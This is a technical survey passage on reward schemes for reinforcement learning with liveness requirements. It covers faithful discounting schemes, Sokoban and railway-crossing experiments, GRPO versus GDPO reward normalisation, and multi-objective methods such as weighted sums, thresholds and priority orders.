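A reward scheme is faithful if maximising the reward provably maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement. The three schemes below are faithful for a single acceptance set F because the return depends on whether visits to F continue, and very little on how often they occur.

**Reduction to reachability.** Hahn and colleagues add a target state t and choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. After each accepting step, the process jumps to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The agent maximises its probability of reaching t. A run with k accepting steps reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1. In the earlier example, action a has a value of 1 and action b a value of 0.99, whatever ζ is.

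The accepting steps of a failing run can still inflate its value. Let a be the probability that a policy satisfies the requirement, and let p be its probability of reaching t. Let f be the expected number of accepting steps before the policy settles into states that it will revisit forever. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1−ζ), it follows that

a ≤ p ≤ a + (1−ζ) f

A finite system has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap δ between the best probability of success and the next best. If (1−ζ) f is below δ for every such policy, then a policy that maximises p also maximises a.

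Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and has no accepting steps before it settles. Another passes through 20 accepting steps and then succeeds with probability 0.8. The second reaches t with probability 1 − 0.2ζ²⁰, which is above the first policy's 0.9 unless ζ is at least 0.966. The general bound requires ζ above 0.995, which is safe but stricter than necessary.

A high ζ slows learning because the agent takes 1/(1−ζ) accepting steps on average to reach t, or 100 steps for ζ = 0.99. Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that, without discounting, the Bellman equation can have several solutions. In a loop that never reaches t, any constant value satisfies the equation, so a learner that starts with all values at 1 never corrects them.

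**Eventual discounting.** Voloshin and colleagues discount only when the agent visits an accepting state. As Jackermeier and Abate describe it, each visit earns γ^c, where c counts the accepting visits. If c counts only the earlier ones, a run with k visits has a return of

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1−γ)

The formula in *DeepLTL* also includes the current visit in c. This multiplies every return by γ and doesn't change which policy is best.

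Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, derived the same return by starting from the reduction to reachability. They give a reward of 1 for every accepting step, including those that don't lead to t, so that the agent doesn't have to wait until the end for its reward. The expected total reward is exactly p/(1−ζ). With γ = ζ, eventual discounting and the reduction to reachability therefore rank all policies in the same order.

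Jackermeier and Abate bound the loss from eventual discounting. The policy with the highest return has a probability of success at most 2 log(1/γ) O below the best possible, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits in runs that fail. They take this maximum over all policies, including randomised ones, so O is often infinite. For example, if a patrol robot could also step into a pit from the corridor, it would visit more rooms before failing the less often it chose to step in. The proof still works if the maximum is taken over deterministic memoryless policies only, and O is then finite in a finite system.

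**Two linked discount factors.** Bozkurt and colleagues use one discount factor, γ_B, in accepting states and another, γ, everywhere else. An accepting state earns 1 − γ_B and other states earn nothing. As both factors approach 1, γ must do so faster:

(1−γ)/(1−γ_B) → 0

This condition holds, for example, if 1−γ is the square of 1−γ_B. Under it, the expected return of every memoryless policy approaches its probability of success. If γ were 1, a run with k accepting visits would have a return of 1 − γ_Bᵏ, the same as its probability of reaching t in the first scheme. The small discount on other steps gives the Bellman equation a unique solution, to which Q-learning can converge.

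The relation between γ_B and γ can affect the agent's choice. A loop that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every d steps has a value of (1−γ_B)/(1−γ_B γ^(d−1)). Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. The safe two-step loop then has a value of 0.999 and the risky action 0.99, so the agent chooses the safe loop. If both factors were 0.99, the safe loop's value would be only 0.50.

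| Scheme | Reward | Discount | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 1 on reaching t | none | ζ → 1 |
| Eventual discounting | 1 per accepting visit | γ after an accepting visit, otherwise none | γ → 1 |
| Two linked factors | 1−γ_B per accepting visit | γ_B after an accepting visit, otherwise γ | γ_B → 1 and (1−γ)/(1−γ_B) → 0 |

### Ties and delays

The first two schemes don't penalise delay. A robot that waits a year between visits gets the same return as one that goes straight back. Waiting and moving can therefore have the same action value, and an agent that always picks a highest-valued action might wait forever.

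Hahn and colleagues illustrate this in their 2018 paper with a single state and two actions that both return to it. One action is accepting and the other isn't, but both have a value of 1 because the agent can always take the accepting action later. Their tool, Mungojerrie, avoids the problem by choosing uniformly at random among the best actions. The event filter relies on random choice for the same reason.

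With two linked factors, delay reduces the return slightly. Suppose the patrol robot uses a counter and is in A while B is due. With the values from the experiments, waiting one step lowers its return by about 0.00001. An exact maximiser would leave immediately, but a learner would need very accurate estimates to notice the difference.

For their main method, Jackermeier and Abate chose to discount every step instead of using a faithful scheme, because in practice they prefer an agent that finishes sooner, even if it succeeds slightly less often. Their agent can therefore prefer action b in their example.

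### Several sets and a faithful reward

To use a faithful scheme with several requirements, a programmer must first turn them into a single acceptance set. Either a counter or a frontier stored in the state can do this. Cai and colleagues use the frontier in what they call an embedded product, where each state combines the system's state and label, the automaton's state and the current frontier. They apply the rewards and discounts of Bozkurt and colleagues to every visit that the frontier rewards.

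The paper's text and formula differ on how to refill the frontier. In the text, the frontier is refilled immediately, except for the set just visited. In the formula, it stays empty until the next visit to an acceptance set, and that visit refills it without earning a reward. Under the formula, a robot that alternates between the two rooms earns nothing for visiting A after the first round. The enlarged automaton would then reject a live run, contrary to a lemma in the paper. A programmer can avoid this problem by implementing the immediate refill.

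Cai and colleagues conclude that their method maximises the probability of success, but one step in their argument is wrong. In their first theorem, they claim that the expected return approaches the probability of eventually visiting one of the acceptance sets. Suppose a robot visits each room once and then falls into a pit. It visits every acceptance set with probability one, but its return is at most 2(1−γ_B), which approaches 0 as γ_B approaches 1.

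The conclusion still holds for finite systems with the immediate refill. By the all-or-nothing property, once a deterministic memoryless policy has settled, it earns rewards for every acceptance set or for none. So, with probability one, it earns rewards infinitely often exactly when it visits every set infinitely often. The theorem by Bozkurt and colleagues then applies if F contains every state in which the agent earns a reward.

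### Limits of the guarantees

These proofs require a finite state space because they rely on having finitely many deterministic memoryless policies and on every policy eventually settling into a group of states that it keeps revisiting. Hasanbeig and colleagues also apply their method to continuous spaces, using neural networks instead of a table of values. They state that theoretical guarantees are not possible there in general and test the method by experiment. Yuan and colleagues, who allow continuous actions as well, also test their method by experiment.

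Even in a finite system, the parameters have to be close enough to their limits, and the learner doesn't know in advance how close that is. The threshold for ζ depends on the gap δ and on the number of accepting steps before a policy settles. Calculating either requires the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. No single value of ζ works for every system. In the example with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, ζ = 0.99 is high enough if the second policy passes through 20 accepting steps, but too low if it passes through 69.

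If some policy succeeds with probability one, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, as does every γ between 0 and 1 in eventual discounting. Two linked discount factors still have a threshold even then. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a safe loop that takes 12 steps is worth slightly less than 0.99, so the agent again prefers the action with a 1 per cent risk of failure.

The proofs also assume exact optimisation. Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of ζ on a system with two chains of states. The first chain has accepting steps throughout but ends in failure, while the second has none until it reaches a loop that succeeds forever. In theory the second is better for every ζ. But after 20,000 training episodes with a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two as equal, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. At higher values of ζ, Q-learning distinguished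 the two chains, and the probability of success jumped to 1.

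## What has been measured

Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss supported the summed reward with experiments instead of a proof. In *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, they timed it on Sokoban boards, tested how errors in the action values affect it, and trained a neural network on a much larger railway-crossing program. In the user study of the journal version, *Adding liveness to behavioral programming*, must-finish labels helped align modules with requirements. That study examined how people write programs, not whether the resulting runs are live. The calculations used below to interpret the results, and the test board with one target, don't come from a published source.

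### Run times on Sokoban boards

The Sokoban study used 20 random boards with one to three boxes and expressed the goal in two ways. In the simultaneous version, the program has a single requirement, whose label is 0 only when every box is on a target. In the other version, each box has its own requirement. The two versions are the same on a board with one box, so only boards with two or three boxes can show a difference.

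One of the two methods was value iteration on the summed reward, which keeps an estimate for every state and action and repeatedly recomputes them all with the Bellman equation until they stop changing. The other method translated the program into an automaton and used degeneralisation. Going from one requirement to several barely changed value iteration's run time but slowed the automaton method. The size of this effect is less clear than its direction because the paper plots the run times without listing them.

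A short calculation explains why value iteration hardly slows down. The board has the same positions and moves in both versions, so each pass over the estimates costs about the same. Only the number of passes can grow. With n requirements, every return lies between −n and n, and each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. If all estimates start at 0, an error of at most ε needs no more than

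ln(n/ε) / ln(1/γ)

passes, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 459 passes for one requirement and 568 for three, an increase of 24 per cent. Degeneralisation can triple the number of states for three requirements.

The study confirms that summing the rewards takes little time. But a short run time doesn't show that the method is correct, since a method that ignored the third box would also be fast.

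The automaton method's slowdown comes from solving the problem with value iteration, which may need hundreds of passes through the graph. A component-based search needs no counter and makes about one pass. It might well be the fastest of the three on boards small enough for value iteration, but the study didn't include it.

The boards also favour the sum. They probably all allow the boxes to rest on targets at the same time, since the study used them for both versions. If so, maximising the sum is sufficient when γ is high enough.

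### Errors in the action values

Value iteration gives almost exact action values on a small board, but a learner has only estimates. Yaacov and his co-authors imitated the estimation errors by adding Gaussian noise to the values. For each noise setting, they drew 1,000 runs with the sampler and recorded the share without a livelock, an endless cycle that leaves a requirement unmet, such as a Sokoban player trapping a box in a corner and then walking around forever.

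With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the share is at most 1.6 percentage points. Even if none of the runs has a livelock, the true rate could be about 0.3 per cent.

The position of the filter's threshold makes some errors much more harmful than others. Under the simultaneous requirement, a push that makes the board unsolvable leaves the label at 1 forever, so m* is exactly 1. The filter forbids this push only because it requires m* to be strictly below 1. Even the slightest underestimate therefore lets the push through, and symmetric noise causes an underestimate half the time. By contrast, if the board stays unsolved for 20 more states after a good move and is solved from then on, m* is about 0.18 for γ = 0.99. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never block this move.

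A programmer could reduce the danger by lowering the limit on m* from 1 to 0.59, halfway between the two values. With the same noise, the fatal push would then get through only about twice in 100,000 tries. But the filter would also block every move after which the solution takes more than about 89 steps.

With one requirement per box, the sum adds a small margin of its own. If a push traps one box while the other needs ten more states to reach a target, m* = 2 − γ¹⁰, or about 1.10, slightly above the limit of 1. The margin disappears if the other box is already on a target.

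Independent noise is also milder than a learner's errors. A neural network tends to make similar errors in similar positions, so it may misjudge a whole class of fatal pushes in the same way. In Q-learning, taking the maximum over several noisy estimates tends to push values upwards, and values that are too high are what allow fatal pushes.

### Training on the railway crossing

The largest experiment used masked PPO on the level-crossing program with its freight and maintenance trains. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a neural network in small steps to choose actions that turned out better than expected. Masking gives unavailable events a probability of 0, which avoids the distortion bppy can cause by giving such events a reward of 0.

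The network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the experiment had 20 repetitions. The largest version of the program had an estimated 11.6 billion states, and the median time to convergence was 9.0 seconds.

These figures show why learning is more appealing than building a graph. At 16 bytes per state, 11.6 billion states would fill about 186 GB, before storing any moves. But even at a million steps per second, a learner would visit less than 0.1 per cent of the states in nine seconds. Fast convergence therefore shows that the network found a policy that does well on the runs it produces, but not how that policy behaves elsewhere. Nine of the 20 repetitions could also have taken far longer without changing the median.

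The paper doesn't state which reward it used for this program, so it is unclear whether the experiment tested a sum. Several modules appear to have must-finish labels, and bppy's default makes a sum likely.

Knowing whether the experiment used a sum or a single reward would not change the assessment much. If it used a sum, the program meets the favourable condition, because a train that has arrived stays arrived. If it used a single reward, the experiment has no bearing on sums.

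### A board with one target and two boxes

None of these programs forces the player or the trains to meet requirements in turn, but a small change to Sokoban would. In this version, the room is an empty four-by-four grid with one target, in the second column from the left and the second row from the bottom. One box starts directly to the right of the target and the other directly above it. Each box has its own requirement, to be on the target infinitely often.

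The player can push the first box left onto the target and right again, then push the second box down onto the target and up again, and repeat this 20-move cycle forever. Both boxes are off the target in half of the cycle's states and one is on it in the other half, so the average unmet count is 1.5. If the player leaves a box on the target for good, the count stays at 1, the lowest possible value. Every live run has to pass through states with a count of 2 to swap the boxes, so an agent that maximises the sum leaves the first box it delivers where it is, for every γ.

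The event filter fails on this board with either threshold, assuming an extra start state with both labels at 0. With c = 1 it forbids every move, as in the patrol. With c = 2 it permits any move after which at least one box can still reach the target, including pushing the other box against a wall, from which it can never return. The sampler can always reach such a push through permitted moves, so it eventually makes one with probability 1.

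| Method | Result on this board |
|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | one box stays on the target forever |
| Filter on the sum, c = 1 | no permitted move |
| Filter on the sum, c = 2 | one box ends up against a wall |
| One filter per requirement | live with probability one |
| Component search | live with probability one |

Separate filters work here because each one keeps its own box away from the walls. As long as both boxes stay on the four middle squares, the player can always bring either one to the target without trapping the other.

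A proper experiment would use many boards like this one, each paired with a copy that has a second target. The second target lets the player satisfy both requirements at once, so a method that succeeds with two targets and fails with one must be failing because of the need to alternate between them. The experiment should also vary the discount factor and the number of fatal pushes.

Small boards can be checked without sampling runs. This room has only 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 arrangements of the player and two distinct boxes, so a computer can list them all and build the graph of permitted moves. For a uniform sampler, it is enough to check that the sampler can't get stuck and that every acceptance set stays reachable. A deterministic policy only requires following the run until an arrangement repeats and checking which labels are 0 on the cycle.

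An experiment on larger boards would have to train agents on the summed reward and compare them with agents whose state records the visited acceptance sets, as in the eight-room experiment by Oura and colleagues. Random exploration should be off during evaluation, and the results should include the longest unmet stretch for each box. A run-time comparison should include a component-based solver as well as the degeneralising one.

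### Rewards built from trees

Two papers from late 2026 add rewards within a behavior tree, a structure that robot programmers use to break a task into parts. The leaves are small checks or actions, and the nodes above them determine how these combine. A sequence node runs each child only after the previous one has succeeded. A parallel node runs all its children at once and succeeds when enough of them succeed.

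*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) uses such a tree as a reward. Each leaf is a small state machine that produces its own reward, and the agent receives the sum over the leaves that the tree executes at that step. Because of the sequence nodes, this sum leaves out stages that the agent hasn't reached yet.

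One study trained attacking programs in a simulated company network to improve its defences. In nearly all settings, attackers trained on the tree's reward reached their goal much more often than those trained on the simulation's original reward. Retraining a defender against them then reduced their success to almost nothing.

The result supports splitting a long task into rewarded stages. It doesn't test whether summing the rewards works better than other ways of combining them, because no competing method combined the same leaves differently. Episodes lasted 100 steps, and the parallel node needed only some of its children to succeed, so the task did not require every part to be met repeatedly.

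Potteiger and colleagues also compared a policy that observed which part of the tree was active with one that didn't. The first learned faster on average, but the two ended up with similar success. In the eight-room experiment, the agent failed when its progress was hidden. The network attackers probably did better because their observations already showed most of what they had achieved.

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) use a sum for a different purpose. They give every part of the tree a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies that part and negative if it violates it. When a parallel node requires all its children to be satisfied, its score is the lowest of theirs. The agent therefore gets no reward for improving any other child, which slows learning.

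The fix is a second reward based on Ψ, a scaled sum of the children's scores. The agent receives γΨ_t − Ψ_{t−1} at step t, and Ψ is set to 0 at the end of the episode. In the discounted total, each Ψ after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. The second reward gives the agent credit for progress on every child along the way, but its total is the same for every run from a given start, so it can't change which policy is best.

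The summed must-finish reward looks similar, but its terms don't fully cancel. A cancelling reward built from the unmet count would be k(s) − γk(s′), and its total would be k(s₀) on every infinite run. The actual reward is k(s) − k(s′), which is lower by (1−γ)k(s′) at each step. The discounted sum of these differences is the discounted unmet average m, so the total is k(s₀) − m, and only m can make an agent prefer one run to another.

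Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tested their method with 20 random seeds, two million training steps and 100 evaluation episodes. One task, called PATROL, asks for a fixed number of repetitions in a small grid. The mean success rates were

- 0.99 for their full method, which also trains on parts of the task before the whole
- 1.00 for a robustness reward alone
- 0.40 for a reward derived from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton
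- 0 for a single reward on completing the task.

The robustness reward is thus enough to explain the success on PATROL. The full method did better on tasks that combine reaching a target with avoiding hazards, scoring 0.64 against 0 in one continuous environment, for example. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner attribute this to the staged training, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the summed term. The automaton's 0.40 also shows that a reward with stronger theory behind it can be harder to learn from.

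The guarantee covers episodes of limited length. If every action has a fixed outcome and a run with a positive net score exists from almost every starting state, a policy that maximises the return satisfies the specification with probability one. When outcomes are random, maximising the return may favour a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin over one that always succeeds narrowly.

### Adding rewards before normalising them

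Developers also train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. These tasks show how adding rewards together affects the training signal, although they involve no liveness requirement because they end with the answer.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them together before calculating the advantage.

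Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that adding the rewards before normalising them erases differences between outcomes. Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. The table gives the second answer's advantage, and the first answer's is the same number with the opposite sign.

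| First answer (correct, format) | Second answer (correct, format) | Add first | Normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, an answer that beats the other on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that beats it on only one. The totals differ by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second, but dividing by the standard deviation removes this distinction. GDPO preserves it, and uses a second normalisation, over all the questions in a training batch, to stop the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

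*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that for groups of at least three answers, when rewards are added first, the advantages depend only on the totals. Different trade-offs between the rewards with the same totals therefore produce the same update.

A reward with a wide range can also drown out one with a narrow range, as *Decomposer* (2026) notes. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Four invented answers show the effect:

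| Correctness | Format | Add first | Normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them leaves little incentive to fix the format of a correct answer. Normalising each reward first gives the two equal influence, so a correct answer in the wrong format does no better than a wrong answer in the right format. A developer who cares more about correctness would have to give its reward more weight.

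In the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues averaged the results of the smaller model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, over five runs. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO, compared with 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7 per cent of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3 per cent. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was close to that of standard GRPO, at 29.3 per cent, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 4.7 per cent before training to zero.

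This is the closest measured result to a starved requirement, since the model improved on one reward and lost the other completely. But the cause differs from the patrol's, where the policy that maximizes the summed reward neglects a room. Here, an answer can be both correct and well formatted, so the best policy earns both rewards, but training failed to find it.

The second experiment trained three models on math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn, and in the smallest model it reached its maximum within about 100 training steps while correctness fell. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 cases. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong for accuracy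 alone.

Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. In a third experiment, with three rewards for writing code, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

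GDPO preserves fewer distinctions between reward combinations than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example with three answers, the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). The normalised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every answer, although they state that GDPO would assign non-zero advantages. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the answers in a group have the same total.

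With three rewards, answers with equal totals can get different advantages. Suppose two of four answers earn only the first reward, one earns only the second, and one only the third. GDPO gives the first two answers an advantage of −0.13 each and the other two 0.13 each, because the second and third rewards are rarer in the group.

Within a single group, GDPO still ranks the answers by a weighted sum, with each reward weighted by 1 over its standard deviation. Normalisation therefore doesn't help with the three-branch program, where no weights make the live branch the only best choice. In that program the two returns add up to −1 on every branch, so GDPO's advantages are all zero. If every run in a group completely neglects the same requirement, that requirement's reward has no spread and provides no training signal.

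## Ways of combining requirements without adding step rewards

A step reward measures only one moment, so an agent can collect a high total while neglecting a requirement forever. A designer can avoid this by scoring each requirement over the whole infinite run, for example by the probability that the run meets it, and then combining the scores. Other methods handle each requirement separately and combine the resulting plans, values or filters only when the agent has to act. The calculations for invented examples don't come from a published source.

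### Adding probabilities

Let P_i be the probability that a policy's run meets requirement i. The designer can ask for the policy with the highest sum P₁ + … + P_n, with or without weights. In the two-room patrol, a robot that stays in A scores 1 + 0 = 1, and a robot that keeps visiting both rooms scores 2. Time in the corridor doesn't lower the score, because P_i depends only on whether the visits continue.

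Adding the probabilities makes sense because they are expectations. Let X_i be 1 if the run meets requirement i and 0 otherwise, so that P_i is the expected value of X_i. Expectations add even when the variables depend on one another, so the sum of the P_i is the expected number of requirements the run meets. The probability of meeting all of them is the expected value of the product X₁X₂…X_n, which depends on whether the same runs meet the different requirements. The separate P_i don't contain this information.

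The policy with the best weighted sum may therefore not have the best chance of meeting every requirement. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which maximizing the sum and maximizing that chance require different actions, whatever the weights. The same conflict arises for a robot that can reach its rooms, A and B, in two ways. A bridge leads to both rooms but holds only with probability 0.4. A chute drops the robot into A or B with equal probability, and the robot cannot leave either room.

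| Choice | P(A) | P(B) | Sum | P(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| chute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is always 0.4 for the bridge and 0.5 for the chute. The robot therefore takes the chute and never meets both requirements.

The sum still gives a lower bound on the probability of meeting everything. A run that fails to do so misses at least one requirement, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities 1 − P_i. It follows that

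P(all) ≥ P₁ + … + P_n − (n−1)

If a policy meets each of ten requirements with probability 0.99, it meets all ten with probability at least 0.9. When the probability for each is 0.9, this lower bound drops to 0 and is uninformative.

Suppose the best policy for meeting all the requirements succeeds with probability 1 − δ. Each of its P_i is at least 1 − δ, so the highest possible sum is at least n(1 − δ). By the bound, any policy that maximises the sum meets all the requirements with probability at least 1 − nδ. When δ = 0, this probability is 1, so if some policy meets all the requirements almost surely, every policy that maximises the sum does too. The same holds for a sum with positive weights, because it reaches its maximum only if every P_i is 1.

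For small δ, the loss is small but not zero. Suppose there are two requirements, and one action meets both with probability 0.9 and otherwise meets neither. A second action meets both with probability 0.81 and otherwise meets exactly one. The expected summed rewards are 1.80 and 1.81, so the agent takes the second action, even though it is less likely to meet both requirements.

The summed step reward, by contrast, can fail even when δ = 0, as it does in the patrol.

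Hammond and colleagues also developed a learning algorithm, Almanac, that maximises a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities for a team of agents. The designer supplies a temporal logic formula and a weight for each requirement, and Almanac runs one automaton per formula alongside the environment. It converges to a globally best joint policy if every agent has access to the full joint policy. Otherwise, it converges to one that no agent can improve alone. If it uses neural networks or other approximations, it only gets close to such a policy. The automata also enlarge the state space, by a factor of up to 1,024 for ten automata with two states each.

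Maximising this sum may require random choices. The smallest automata for the patrol don't record which room the robot has just left, so a deterministic memoryless policy still scores at most 1, while one that tosses a coin in the corridor scores 2. Almanac can find such a policy because its policies give every action a positive probability.

### Thresholds and trade-off curves

A designer can set a minimum probability for each requirement instead of a weight. Etessami and colleagues consider a server that must eventually answer every request from each of two clients. If the server can't guarantee this for both, the designer might demand a probability of 0.99 for one client and 0.9 for the other. Their algorithm either finds a policy that meets all the minimums or shows that none exists.

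The algorithm first turns the requirements into goals of reaching suitable parts of the system. It then solves a linear program based on the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the system, but possibly doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. The policy may need both memory and random choices.

The simplest example by Etessami and colleagues has two goals and three actions. Action a₁ reaches only goal 1, with probability 0.6. Action a₂ reaches only goal 2, with probability 0.8. Action a₃ reaches each goal with probability 0.5. An agent that picks among the actions at random can achieve any mixture of these results.

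The trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, is the set of results where no policy can do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Here it consists of two line segments, one from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and one from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8).

Under a weighted sum, only a corner of this curve can be the unique best result. If goal 1 has weight w and goal 2 has weight 1 − w, action a₁ is best for w above 5/6, a₂ is best for w below 3/8, and a₃ is best in between. No weights make (0.55, 0.25) the unique best result, but a designer can get it by setting thresholds of 0.55 and 0.25, which the agent meets by choosing a₁ or a₃ with equal probability.

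A designer who doesn't know which thresholds are realistic can compute the curve first, but an exact curve may be too large. Etessami and colleagues construct systems with two goals in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. They therefore compute an approximate curve that contains, for every achievable result, a point whose probabilities, multiplied by 1 + ε, are at least as high as that result's. This takes time polynomial in the size of the system and in 1/ε but, according to Chatterjee and colleagues, exponential in the number of requirements.

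Weighted sums are still useful for tracing the curve. In *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, Quatmann and Katoen (2020) solve one weighted sum after another. Each solution gives a point that some policy achieves and a line that no policy can go beyond. In the example with three actions, five weighted sums are enough. Putting all the weight on one goal and then on the other finds a₁ and a₂. Weights of 4/7 and 3/7 find a₃. Two more sums confirm that nothing lies beyond the two straight lines. In Quatmann and Katoen's experiments, this approach was faster than an existing tool based on linear programming.

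Like the sum, separate thresholds do not measure whether the same run meets every requirement. The chute meets a threshold of 0.5 for each room, although no run visits both infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues study this distinction for long-run average rewards. A "conjunctive" condition sets a separate probability for each reward, so different runs may satisfy different parts. A "joint" condition sets one probability for satisfying all parts in the same run. The two conditions are equivalent when the probabilities are 1.

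A conjunctive condition is useful when the requirements need different percentages. In one of their examples, a download service promises an adequate speed to 60 per cent of its free connections and 95 per cent of its premium ones. Their algorithm for conjunctive conditions takes time exponential in the number of rewards, compared with polynomial time for a joint condition.

With the method of Etessami and colleagues, the designer can add "visit both rooms infinitely often" as a third requirement with its own threshold. If this threshold is 0.4, the robot has to take the bridge. The original patrol doesn't need a third requirement. A robot that chooses its moves at random there meets both original requirements almost surely, so the trade-off curve is the single point (1, 1).

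### Priority orders

A designer who can't choose weights or thresholds may still be able to rank the requirements. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues) looks for policies that maximise the probability of meeting the most important requirement, then chooses among them to maximise the probability of meeting the next, and so on down the list. The later *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) covers both priority orders and weights. It translates the requirements into a single reward that is faithful to the designer's preference. Hahn, Perez and colleagues added this translation to their tool Mungojerrie.

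If some policy meets all the requirements with probability one, a priority order finds one. The first step keeps only policies that meet the top requirement with probability one. Some of these also meet the next requirement with probability one, and the same holds at every later step. When no such policy exists, a priority order can go wrong in the same way as a sum. In the example with the bridge and the chute, the robot takes the chute whichever room is ranked first.

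Strict priority also rules out compromise between goals. In the example with three actions, putting goal 1 first leads to a₁, which never reaches goal 2. Choosing a₃ instead would raise the probability of goal 2 from 0 to 0.5 and lower that of goal 1 by only 0.1. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows such compromises by adding tolerances. For each goal in order of priority, the method keeps every policy whose return is within a chosen distance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.1 for goal 1, the agent picks a₃.

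Tolerances make learning harder. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note that earlier methods for priority orders were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to such orders. With a tolerance, for example, how much the agent may still give up depends on how much it has already given up, which the current state doesn't include.

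The order must apply to probabilities, not to discounted step rewards. If the patrol robot starts in A and the step reward for A comes first in the order, with no tolerance, the robot never leaves A, because any trip to B lowers the return for A.

### Liveness first, average reward second

Many systems have to earn an ordinary reward as well as meet their liveness requirements. In Kazemi and colleagues' method, the designer supplies an absolute liveness requirement and a reward. The method gives the requirement higher priority and then maximises the average reward. It applies to communicating systems, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In such a system, the highest achievable probability of meeting an absolute liveness requirement is either 0 or 1.

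For liveness alone, the scheme gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton makes an accepting transition, and the agent maximises the long-run average, which needs no discount factor. A patrol robot whose state includes the counter from degeneralisation completes a round every four steps, so it averages 1/4. Waiting forever averages 0 and a slower patrol averages less than 1/4, so the robot has no reason to delay.

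The guarantee requires a communicating system. In the earlier example from Jackermeier and Abate, which has a dead end, the safe action averages 0.5 and the risky one 0.99, so an agent that maximises the average chooses the risky action.

To add the ordinary reward, Kazemi and colleagues use one extra bit of memory. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, a penalty makes every step worth less than the worst ordinary step. An accepting transition returns the bit to 0. The agent can also take a large penalty to reset the bit or the automaton, and these resets keep the enlarged system communicating.

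Suppose the patrol robot earns 1 for every step that ends in A, and β = 0.01. It waits in A for 100 steps on average, then goes to B and returns to A in four steps. Its average reward is 101/104, or about 0.97, and it visits both rooms infinitely often with probability one. A smaller β brings the average closer to 1 but makes visits to B less frequent.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that for any ε above 0, a small enough β and large enough penalties give a policy with finite memory whose average reward is within ε of the best. The suitable values of β and the penalties depend on the system. An exactly optimal policy may need infinite memory, because the gaps between required visits have to keep growing.

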